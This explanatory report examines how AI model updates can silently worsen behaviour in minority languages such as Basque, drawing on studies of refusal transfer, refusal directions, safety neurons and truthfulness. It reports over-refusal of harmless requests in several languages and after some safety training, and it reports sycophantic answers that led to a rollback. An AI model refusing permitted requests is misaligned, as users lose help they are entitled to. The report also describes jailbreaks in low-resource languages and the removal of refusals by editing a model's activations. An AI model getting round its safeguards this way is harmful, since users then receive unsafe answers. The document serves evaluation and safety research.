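# Silent behavioral regressions between AI model versions for speakers of minority languages

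## What a silent regression in one language is

A behavioral regression is a change for the worse in an AI model's behavior from one version to the next. The new version might refuse harmless questions that the old one answered, or agree more readily with users who are wrong. The regression is silent if the developer didn't announce it and, as far as outsiders know, didn't measure it. Researchers do most of their published safety work in English, so a regression that affects only a smaller language can stay silent for a long time.

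In a hypothetical case, a developer updates its chatbot, and over-refusal of medical questions (the share of harmless ones that the model declines to answer) falls from 3% to 2% in English but rises from 4% to 8% in Basque. The developer announces fewer needless refusals, which is true for nearly everyone who reads the announcement. But a Basque speaker who asks a harmless medical question, such as the dose of a common painkiller, is now twice as likely to get a refusal, and cannot tell from one refusal whether the update caused it.

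### What changes when a version changes

Developers train a new model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns its languages by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection, mostly web pages. In post-training, it learns its manner, its refusals and other assistant behavior from example answers and from scores that people or other models give to its own answers. A developer who redoes only post-training can still change how the product refuses in every language.

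Companies that build on a model can usually ask for an exact version. On its *Chat Latest* page, OpenAI calls such a fixed version a snapshot and recommends it for keeping behavior consistent. OpenAI also offers the name "chat-latest", which follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, this name moved to a new snapshot in June, August and October 2026. Google Cloud has similar names for its Gemini models. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, "opus" means Opus 5.5 for people who connect through Anthropic and Opus 4.6 for those who connect through Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration* page. People who simply chat with a model have less control over the version. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

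A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model's name never change, but lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic as parts that can. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

One such part is the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. OpenAI used it in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten answers, after several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after shipping it.

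A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers. In Claude Code, requests flagged by the classifiers of Anthropic's Fable models go to a different model, so a retrained classifier that handles Basque badly could change what Basque speakers get. Routing, the choice of which model or server handles a request, can also change what they get. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it sends messages with signs of acute distress to a particular model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault in summer 2025 that sent 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers in the worst hour. It also reports that Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation users were describing. Neither the postmortem nor Anthropic's account of the Fable classifiers breaks down the effects by users' language.

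Some studies of compression have measured its effects by language. Quantization stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision, for example 4 bits each instead of 16, to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, compressed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that safety deteriorated more in Korean and Arabic than in English. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports the same pattern in basic language ability. At 3 bits, one small model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) grew by a factor of 1.35 in English and 4.37 in Arabic.

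The effect isn't universal. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate multilingual loss in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but that model is much larger, and the test covered ability, not refusals. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) reports that human evaluators noticed damage where automatic scores showed none, so a good automatic score is only weak evidence that a language is unharmed. Losses were worst in languages with non-Latin scripts and in those least like English. Basque uses the Latin alphabet but has a grammar very unlike English, so it's hard to guess from these results how it would fare.

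### Minority languages and low-resource languages

A minority language is one that a smaller part of a country's people speak, such as Basque or Welsh. A low-resource language has little text for training or testing, however many speakers it has. Javanese, for example, is low-resource despite having tens of millions of speakers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. By that rule, Bengali was low-resource, even with 285 million native speakers by the paper's count. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026).

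It's plausible that scarce text makes a model behave worse in a language, while minority status makes it less likely that anyone finds out, because the users are few and most also speak a bigger language. A Basque speaker who gets a poor answer can ask again in Spanish and never complain. Published tests tend to cover large low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili, so much of the evidence on Basque or Welsh is by analogy with those languages.

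### Three behaviors and how to measure them

Refusal calibration is how well a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. MultiJail, built by Deng and colleagues, tests for unsafe responses with 315 harmful prompts in English and in nine other languages. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal with 250 harmless English prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and also includes 200 harmful counterparts. A tester needs both kinds of prompt because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on MultiJail.

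XSTest also shows how much a system prompt alone can affect refusals. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with the system prompt that its developer, Meta, originally supplied, and 14% without it. In both conditions it partially refused another 15% to 22%, for instance by declining and then answering anyway, so a tester has to decide in advance whether to count partial refusals.

In a language that a model handles poorly, an update can also raise the unsafe response rate without making the model more willing to answer harmful prompts. Deng and colleagues sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, the last meaning irrelevant or incoherent. If an update makes a model more fluent in Javanese, some incoherent answers to harmful prompts may become coherent and harmful, and so count as unsafe instead of invalid.

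Whether models err more by complying with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones depends on the models and languages tested. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found models that often complied with harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models refused harmless prompts more often in Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, than in English in all 20 comparisons. The English refusal rates were 1.5% to 2.8%.

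Honesty is how well a model's assertions match the information it has, including whether it admits doubt. Testers measure honesty by asking questions with known answers, or by putting a false claim in a question and counting how often the model goes along with it. An update can quickly make a model less honest. OpenAI changed GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and, according to its *Model Release Notes*, reverted the model four days later because its answers were overly agreeable.

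Character is a model's stable manner and the values it expresses, such as warmth, candor and caution. It can't be scored by counting right answers, so testers usually have people, or a grader model (a language model that scores another model's answers), rate many replies for a trait, and then compare the averages. Whether a shift in tone is a regression is partly a matter of taste, which may differ between languages. A breezy, informal tone can seem friendly in English but rude in a language whose pronouns mark respect.

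### Gap, regression and uneven shift

The Indian-language result is a language gap, a difference between two languages in the same model version. It carries no information about direction. The gap may have been wider a year earlier, or it may have opened with the latest update. MultiJail's original results, now three years old, show how far apart the two ideas can be. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of the Bengali prompts and GPT-4 to 12.7%, while both stayed below 1% in English. Someone who moved from the first model to the second would still have faced a wide gap, and would have seen a big improvement in Bengali. (OpenAI offered the two side by side, so this was not an update in the strict sense.)

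To find a regression, a tester has to give the same prompts to the old and new versions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, tabulating over-refusal for each language tested, including Basque, before and after a round of safety training. However, the "after" models are the researchers' own, not product releases.

With two versions and two languages there are four numbers. Write $r$ for a rate where higher is worse, such as over-refusal. The uneven shift in a language $L$ is the change there minus the change in English over the same update:

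$$\text{uneven shift}(L) = (r_L^{\text{new}} - r_L^{\text{old}}) - (r_{\text{English}}^{\text{new}} - r_{\text{English}}^{\text{old}})$$

For the Basque case this gives (8 − 4) − (2 − 3) = 5 percentage points, which is also how much the language gap grew.

| Over-refusal | Old version | New version | Change |
| - | - | - | - |
| English | 3% | 2% | −1 |
| Basque | 4% | 8% | +4 |
| Gap (Basque minus English) | 1 | 6 | +5 |

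Subtracting the English change removes effects the update had in both languages, such as a general tightening on medical topics. A developer also has to look at the change in each language separately, because the difference alone can hide a regression or suggest one that didn't happen. If over-refusal had risen by 4 points in both languages, the uneven shift would be zero, but Basque speakers would be just as badly off. If Basque had stayed at 4% while English fell from 3% to 1%, the shift would be 2 points, even though Basque had not regressed and had only missed an improvement. Sample size matters too, since a rise from 4% to 8% on 100 test questions is four extra refusals.

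Rates also don't show how many individual answers changed. Suppose the developer asks both versions the same 1,000 harmless questions in Basque, and refusals rise from 40 to 80. The new version might refuse 40 questions that the old one answered, and still refuse all the questions the old one refused. It could also refuse 70 that the old one answered and answer 30 that the old one refused. Each of those 70 is a negative flip, a test item that the old version handled well and the new one handles badly.

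The negative flip rate comes from work on image recognition, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined it as negative flips divided by all test items. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the idea to language. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides only by the items that the old version got right. In the Basque example, the first definition gives 7% and the second gives 7.3%. The two differ more when the old version did badly, as it may well have in a language with little data.

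Flips are common. Across five updates of open-weight models, Sheng and Lu found 10 to 17 flips per update on a coding test where the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems they counted. Their tests cover knowledge, math and code, so they don't show how often refusals flip. They also made the models answer deterministically. Chat products normally use random sampling, under which some flips would be due to chance.

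### Why averages hide the change

Suppose a language makes up 0.1% of a product's traffic, and an update raises the over-refusal rate in that language from 2% to 20% while the rate in every other language stays at 2%. Out of a million harmless requests, 1,000 are in that language, and refusals among them go from 20 to 200. Total refusals go from 20,000 to 20,180, which raises the overall rate by 0.018 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 140.

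Monitoring live traffic does catch some regressions. OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. A monitor that tracks only the total across all languages would miss a regression in a language this small. Complaints are not much better. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, eight times the share of the language in this example, and the company still found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation.

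Giving every language equal weight helps somewhat, but the average can still hide a very low score. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reworked earlier harmlessness scores for several models in up to ten languages in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 out of 100 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower minimum (62.6 against 70.1). They recommend reporting the lowest score next to the average. This is a good way to show gaps between languages, but it isn't enough for checking an update, since one language's score can drop a lot without becoming the lowest.

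### How little research looks beyond English

The same work also reviews nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. Yong and colleagues searched abstracts from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology, for the words "safe" or "safety", then read and labeled the papers by hand. They discarded 28% as off-topic. In the rest, English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

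In the review by Yong and colleagues, smaller languages mostly appear in studies that cover many languages. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered some 30 languages and had little room for what is particular to each. The search would have missed papers that use other words for safety or were published elsewhere, so the proportions matter more than the exact counts. None of the review's categories concerns change between model versions. Yong and colleagues also examined 24 top-ranked models that came with a system report. Of these models, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing.

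## Whether refusal training in one language reaches others

Few developers describe multilingual safety training, so many of the refusals that a Basque speaker sees may come from training in English. That would require cross-lingual transfer, the spread of a behavior trained in one language to languages not used in that training. Experiments on open models show that refusals transfer, often strongly, but the amount varies widely by model and language. In a few cases, safety training made a model's answers less safe outside English.

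### How a refusal could cross from English

In pretraining, a model learns to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages, at least those it knows well. Post-training in English then teaches it to refuse requests it represents as harmful. If a harmful Basque request has a similar representation, the model can refuse it even if the refusal training contained no Basque.

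A model that is weak in Basque may fail to detect that a request is harmful, especially if the request uses a local name for something such as a drug. It may also interpret the request correctly and still not refuse, because its representation of the Basque words is too different from that of the English words that training linked to refusal. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which a Mistral model complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

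A developer who adds Basque to the refusal training relies less on transfer from other languages, but may need a reward model that can score answers in Basque. A reward model scores answers during training by predicting which ones people would prefer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose it picks the better of two answers with probability $p$. The training then pushes the model the right way a share $p$ of the time and the wrong way otherwise, for a net push of $2p - 1$. That is 0.8 if the reward model is right 90% of the time, and zero if it is right half the time, as it would be by guessing. Oppong and colleagues cite studies in which English reward models improved refusals in other languages, but they call the benefit in low-resource languages disputed.

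Many of the experiments below use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. DPO needs no separate reward model, so these experiments don't show how much damage a poor reward model would do.

### Training in English and in many languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that training multilingual models on English preference data alone also made their output less toxic in many other languages. This is an early reason for optimism, but refusals may be harder to transfer. A model can become less toxic just by choosing milder words, but to refuse well it has to work out what a request is for.

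Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested refusals in twelve European languages. They started from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals others had already removed by editing the weights. The edited models gave unsafe answers to 59% and 68% of the harmful test prompts. Krasnodębska and colleagues then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with four sets of examples. Each language in a set contributed 2,889 pairs of answers, and the test had 1,400 other harmful prompts per language.

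The table gives average unsafe response rates. The better-resourced group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The less-resourced group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Refusal training | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, less-resourced | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, less-resourced |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Meta's original | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
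| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six better-resourced languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English-only training brought the 70B model's unsafe response rate below 0.1% in English but left it at 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all twelve languages brought the Slovak and Slovenian rates below 1.5%. However, the English-only set was a twelfth the size of the full one, so the difference may be partly due to fewer examples.

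On the 8B model, English-only training did better on average than training on all twelve languages, although the paper's text describes the twelve-language set as the best for both models. The larger model's results are therefore the main support for the paper's conclusion that training in English alone does not ensure safety in other languages.

English-only training left the 8B model with low rates of unsafe answers, but it also cut the share of answers in the same language as the question by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovenian speaker might get a refusal in a language they hadn't used, which a count of unsafe answers would not show.

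Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same number of examples for each. Training in English worked best, leaving an average of 2.5% unsafe answers across the twelve languages. Training in Latvian worked worst, leaving an average of 20.8%, and the model still complied with 35% of the harmful prompts in English. Even in Latvian, the English-trained model gave slightly fewer unsafe answers (6.2%) than the Latvian-trained model (8.1%).

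The paper reports that transfer works better between related languages. After training in Slovak, for example, the model gave fewer unsafe answers in Czech (4.6%) than in any other language, including Slovak. But relatedness doesn't reliably predict transfer. Latvian and Lithuanian are closely related, yet 18.0% of Lithuanian answers were unsafe after training in Latvian, compared with 14.7% after training in Polish. Training in Spanish reduced unsafe answers in Portuguese, and vice versa, but training in English reduced them more in both languages.

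Both models could refuse requests before someone removed that behavior, so restoring refusals in Latvian is probably easier than creating them for the first time. All twelve languages are official languages of countries, so refusal training could transfer less well to Basque or Welsh.

English-only safety training can also make models less safe. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, trained a small set of each model's parameters on English refusals, then tested the models with harmful prompts translated into languages including Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Afrikaans, Nepali and Thai. On one test set, Llama-3.1-8B's average unsafe response rate fell from 30.2% to 7.2%, but Gemma-2-9B's rose from 7.8% to 42.9%. Gemma's rate also rose on MultiJail, from 10.9% to 23.5%. The paper doesn't break these results down by language, so the rise can't be compared with any change in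 English. The figures should also be read with some caution, because another table in the paper has identical results for Gemma and Llama under one training method.

### Training on 44 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes a much broader training experiment. Its pipeline takes a harmful English prompt, replaces the harmful words with labeled blanks, and translates the rest. It then fills the blanks in the target language, using harmful content to make training prompts that the model should refuse and harmless content to make ones it should answer. The training data cover 44 languages and the test data cover 60, so 16 languages appear only in the test data.

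The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate example refusals and helpful answers, then applied DPO to pairs of the model's own answers. The table shows results for four released models on test prompts that the researchers derived from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and kept out of training. Each cell gives the unsafe response rate followed by the over-refusal rate, both averaged over languages.

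| Model | As released | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
| - | - | - | - |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% / 10.3% | 3.0% / 13.4% | 1.4% / 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% / 23.2% | 3.0% / 13.5% | 1.3% / 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% / 4.5% | 1.7% / 14.1% | 2.0% / 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% / 2.7% | 4.3% / 28.4% | 2.9% / 19.8% |

The unsafe response rate ended below 3% in every model. The share of harmless prompts refused fell in both Apertus models but rose from 2.7% to 19.8% in Olmo. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would have missed this increase and considered Olmo's update a success.

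The over-refusal figures may be too high. When people who knew the languages checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. They often disagreed because a softened request still seemed harmful to them. Labeling errors can't easily explain Olmo's rise, since the same prompts were used before and after training. The training also made the models worse at mathematics. Llama's score on a set of school math problems fell from 84.0 to 68.5.

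The paper reports that the 16 languages left out of training improved nearly as much as the trained ones. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on a smaller scale when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on several languages, leaving out a different one each time. Unsafe answers in the omitted language fell by more than half in all five cases, which included Nepali and Afrikaans. This could help languages too small to get their own training data. Training on many languages seems to carry over to new ones more reliably than training on English alone, although none of these studies compared the two using equal amounts of data.

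### A method that helped on average and failed in Hebrew

A multilingual method can still make one language worse. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, propose a way to edit a model's weights directly, and compare it with an earlier training method called MPO. MPO tries to make a model prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as it does in English. Liang and colleagues translated 313 harmful English prompts into seven languages by machine, and a grader model counted the unsafe answers. These are the counts for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, before and after MPO:

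| Language | Before | After | Change |
| - | - | - | - |
| English | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Chinese | 61 | 22 | −39 |
| Vietnamese | 31 | 9 | −22 |
| Japanese | 149 | 78 | −71 |
| Thai | 69 | 23 | −46 |
| Indonesian | 104 | 70 | −34 |
| Bengali | 179 | 152 | −27 |
| Hebrew | 109 | 135 | +26 |
| All eight | 708 | 489 | −219 |

Across all eight languages, the unsafe response rate fell from 28.3% to 19.5%. In Hebrew it rose from 34.8% to 43.1%, while in English it fell from 1.9% to zero. The uneven shift in Hebrew is therefore 8.3 − (−1.9) = 10.2 percentage points. At least 26 of the Hebrew prompts must be negative flips, which went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. Tracking only the worst language's score would also have missed the rise, because Bengali had the most unsafe answers both before and after.

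The rise could be due to chance. If the two Hebrew counts came from separate samples of prompts, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in thirty, and Liang and colleagues made 56 such comparisons by testing MPO on seven models in eight languages. The only other rise was a single extra unsafe answer in Indonesian. In Hebrew, MPO reduced unsafe answers from 39 to 36 on the larger Llama-3.2-3B, and by a lot on all five Qwen models. But Liang and colleagues' own weight-editing method also raised the Hebrew count slightly on both Llama models, by 6 and 7 answers, so Hebrew may be a particular weakness of these models.

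Some of the rise may also come from more coherent Hebrew rather than a greater willingness to comply, since Llama-3.2-1B is so small that it scored only 26.5% on a multilingual knowledge test.

### Refusal directions

Researchers have also looked inside models to see whether refusals in different languages use the same machinery. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the refusal direction, researchers average the activations for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for many harmless ones:

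$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that this difference controls refusals. Removing the part of the activations along $r$ stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding $r$ to the activations makes it more likely to refuse.

In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction found in one language also controls refusal in others, using 14 languages. They computed the direction from the models' activations on English prompts and removed it while the models answered prompts in other languages. Refusals almost disappeared in those languages too. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, and the models complied with roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests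 with any of the four sources. This is strong evidence that the languages share a refusal mechanism, because the researchers changed the activations directly and the behavior changed as a result. But only one of the languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource, and the model they tested already complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba before the direction was removed.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a minority language of Russia, and Belarusian is effectively one in Belarus, where daily life is mostly in Russian. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts.

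| Language | Normal model | English direction removed | English direction added |
| - | - | - | - |
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

The normal model complied with 5% of requests in English. The results for Belarusian, which is close to the much better-resourced Russian, are much like those for the languages Wang and colleagues tested. In Bashkir and Tajik, the normal model already refused few requests, so the last column is more informative than the effect of removing refusals. Adding the English direction more than halved compliance in both languages but didn't make the model reliably safe.

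The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts worked much less well. On English prompts, removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance to 93%, but removing the Bashkir direction left it at 6%. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusals don't reliably control refusals in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction raised compliance on Belarusian prompts from 25% to 72%.

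The compliance rates can overstate how often attacks succeed, because Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if it is incoherent. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was 24%, but a separate count of successful attacks gave 16%. The gap could be wider in Bashkir if the model writes it poorly. The prompts came from Google's translation service. Ivanova had to rely on Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check them, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

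Oppong and colleagues asked whether harmful prompts in four African languages (Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili) move a model's activations along the English refusal direction at all. For each language $L$ they computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, $r_L$, and measured how much of the English direction it contains:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} = \cos\theta \times \frac{\lVert r_L \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{English}} \rVert}$$

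Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. A share of 100% would mean harmful prompts in $L$ push the model toward refusal as strongly as English ones do, and 0% would mean they don't push it that way at all. Across Mistral, Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and often slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama (27%). Native speakers who read the models' answers also found Llama's refusals comparatively better in Swahili.

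The shares are low mostly because, with that one exception, $r_L$ was nearly at right angles to the English direction. It was also shorter, at about 0.3 to 0.6 times the length. Both estimates are derived from the paper's figures.

Oppong and colleagues measured activations but did not alter them, so their results are correlations. They also warn that the models split Amharic text into so many fragments that the splitting may distort the measurements before refusal is involved.

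The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues showed that one direction in the model's activations controls refusals in languages where the model already refuses well. Oppong and colleagues showed that in some other languages, harmful prompts hardly move the activations along that direction. Ivanova's Tajik result fits both findings. The model rarely refuses harmful Tajik prompts on its own, but it is able to, since it refused more than half of them when Ivanova pushed its activations along the English direction. Researchers still dispute whether to call such a direction universal and how far these results extend to larger models.

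### Shared safety neurons

Zhang and colleagues looked for the individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that matter for refusals. For each language, they identified neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones, then picked out those it shared with English. These shared neurons made up less than 0.3% of the model. Switching them off in Qwen3-8B raised the unsafe response rate in languages other than English from 18.1% to 27.6%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons barely changed it. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the shared neurons raised the rate from 34.3% to 40.7%.

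In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended this to chains of connected neurons across layers. They found that languages whose chains overlapped more with the English ones had safer answers before any intervention, and lost more safety when the researchers disabled the overlap. Liang and colleagues found that low-resource languages share fewer safety neurons with English, and with each other, than high-resource languages do. Strengthening the English safety neurons reduced unsafe answers in several languages, but by very different amounts.

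These studies used translated prompts, which tend to keep the structure of the English original and could make the languages look more alike inside the model than natural text would. Zhang and colleagues argue that translation keeps the meaning constant, so any remaining difference comes from the language. In the study by Oppong and colleagues, native speakers rewrote the translated prompts with local expressions and references. The rewritten prompts gave almost the same direction as the translations, so wording may matter less here than the choice of language. But this is only a partial check, because the rewrites also started from translations and the study covers only four languages.

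### What transfer implies for a new version

The studies of directions and neurons examine one version of a model at a time, so they help to explain language gaps. The training experiments do measure change, but the "new versions" in them are the researchers' own. They show that refusals in a language can change although the developer trained on no text in it, which is not enough to explain why that language would get worse while English gets better. Suppose a language always receives a fixed fraction $t$ of the change in English. Then

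$$\text{uneven shift}(L) = (t - 1) \times \text{change in English}$$

If an update lowers the unsafe response rate in English by 4 points and $t$ is 0.5, the rate in the other language falls by 2 points, which is an uneven shift of +2 but not a regression. If the update instead raises the English rate by 4 points, the other language's rate rises by 2, and testing only in English would give some warning. In this simple model, a language gets worse while English improves only if $t$ is negative, as it was for Hebrew. Real transfer isn't a fixed fraction, and a developer can't predict it from the language's results in the previous version. Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals that transferred well at first.

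Refusals in a language can also weaken when a developer redoes post-training with less multilingual data than before, because the new version may not keep the old refusals. Results for the 70B Llama model suggest how large the effect could be. Meta's released version gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of the English prompts and 7.4% of the Slovenian ones. After Krasnodębska and colleagues took the version without refusals and retrained it in English only, the rates were below 0.1% and 19.8%. If a developer had shipped that model as an update, the rate of unsafe answers in Slovenian would have risen by about 12 percentage points and the gap between the two languages would have widened by nearly 16, while tests in English would have shown almost perfect refusals.

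## Whether honesty and character carry over between languages

Honesty may be harder to transfer between languages than refusals. A model can refuse almost any harmful request with the same sentence, but to give a true answer it must know the fact and recall it when asked in that language. Honesty also has several parts that an update can change separately: giving true answers, admitting ignorance, having confidence that matches accuracy, and not deferring to the user's opinion. Researchers have tested all of these in several languages, but mostly by comparing languages within one version of a model.

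### True answers in Basque, Catalan and Galician

For *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues commissioned professional translations of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that invite common misconceptions. The translations were into Spanish and three minority languages of Spain: Basque, Catalan and Galician. They tested 12 open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Six were base models, which have had only pretraining, and six were the same models after post-training.

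People rated four models' answers to the same 100 questions in each language. The table shows the percentage they judged truthful.

| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Gemma 2 27B, post-trained | 73 | 73 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 67 | 70 | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 67 | 61 | 63 | 51 | 34 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 36 | 58 | 58 | 60 | 54 |

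The paper calls the differences between languages smaller than expected. That description fits Gemma, which had an 11-point gap between English and Basque, better than the smaller Llama model, which gave half as many true answers in Basque as in English. Each figure is based on 100 questions and could be off by about 10 points. The base model's scores in Spanish, Catalan and Galician are also inflated, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful and the model often gave uninformative answers in those languages but rarely in English or Basque.

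A grader model scored the answers to all 817 questions. The numbers shown here are the percentages of answers it judged truthful for base models and their post-trained versions.

| Model | English, before and after | Basque, before and after |
| - | - | - |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3 → 66.2 | 37.1 → 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 → 71.0 | 38.6 → 40.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.2 → 75.9 | 48.2 → 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 → 79.1 | 47.0 → 49.8 |
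| Gemma 2 9B | 46.0 → 82.9 | 40.4 → 68.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.7 → 84.0 | 41.2 → 73.1 |

Post-training made the Gemma models much more truthful in both English and Basque. It raised the truthfulness scores of three of the four Llama models by about 30 points in English but by less than 4 in Basque. This shows that a large gain in English can come with almost none in Basque, though it isn't a clean measure of transfer because the developers may have included several languages in post-training.

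The same scores allow a comparison between released versions, which Calvo Figueras and colleagues don't discuss. Llama 3.1 succeeded Llama 3, and both came out in 2024. These are the changes in the percentage of truthful answers from the post-trained Llama 3 to the post-trained Llama 3.1:

| Size | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| 8B | +4.8 | −0.1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | −6.8 |
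| 70B | +3.2 | −5.5 | −6.5 | −2.7 | −1.9 |

Truthfulness improved in English at both model sizes and worsened in every other language, though the 8B model's change in Spanish is negligible. The 8B model's share of untruthful answers rose by 6.8 percentage points in Basque and fell by 4.8 in English, a difference of 11.6 points. At least 55 of the 817 Basque questions must be negative flips, where a truthful answer became untruthful.

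If the two Basque scores came from separate samples of questions, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The score fell by about the same amount (7.1 points) on a machine-translated version of the test. The 70B model's drop in Basque is small enough to be due to chance, but its drops in Spanish and Catalan probably aren't.

The main weakness of this evidence is the grader model. Its agreement with human raters was 0.74 in English but 0.60 in Basque, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and nobody rated the Llama 3.1 answers by hand. The 8B model also got worse in Basque and better in English on a multiple-choice version of the test, but by only 1.2 and 1.9 points respectively.

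A false answer isn't necessarily dishonest, since several base models had trouble understanding the Basque questions at all. Many questions are also about the United States, such as one on what the law forbids people to do to a flag, so the test doesn't show how well a model handles misconceptions common among Basque speakers.

### Admitting ignorance

As with refusals, a tester has to count two kinds of error, wrong answers and needless admissions of ignorance. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) counts both, using solvable and unsolvable math problems in English, French and Greek. Most models rarely called any problem unsolvable under an ordinary prompt, but all of them did it much more often when the prompt mentioned that a problem might be unsolvable.

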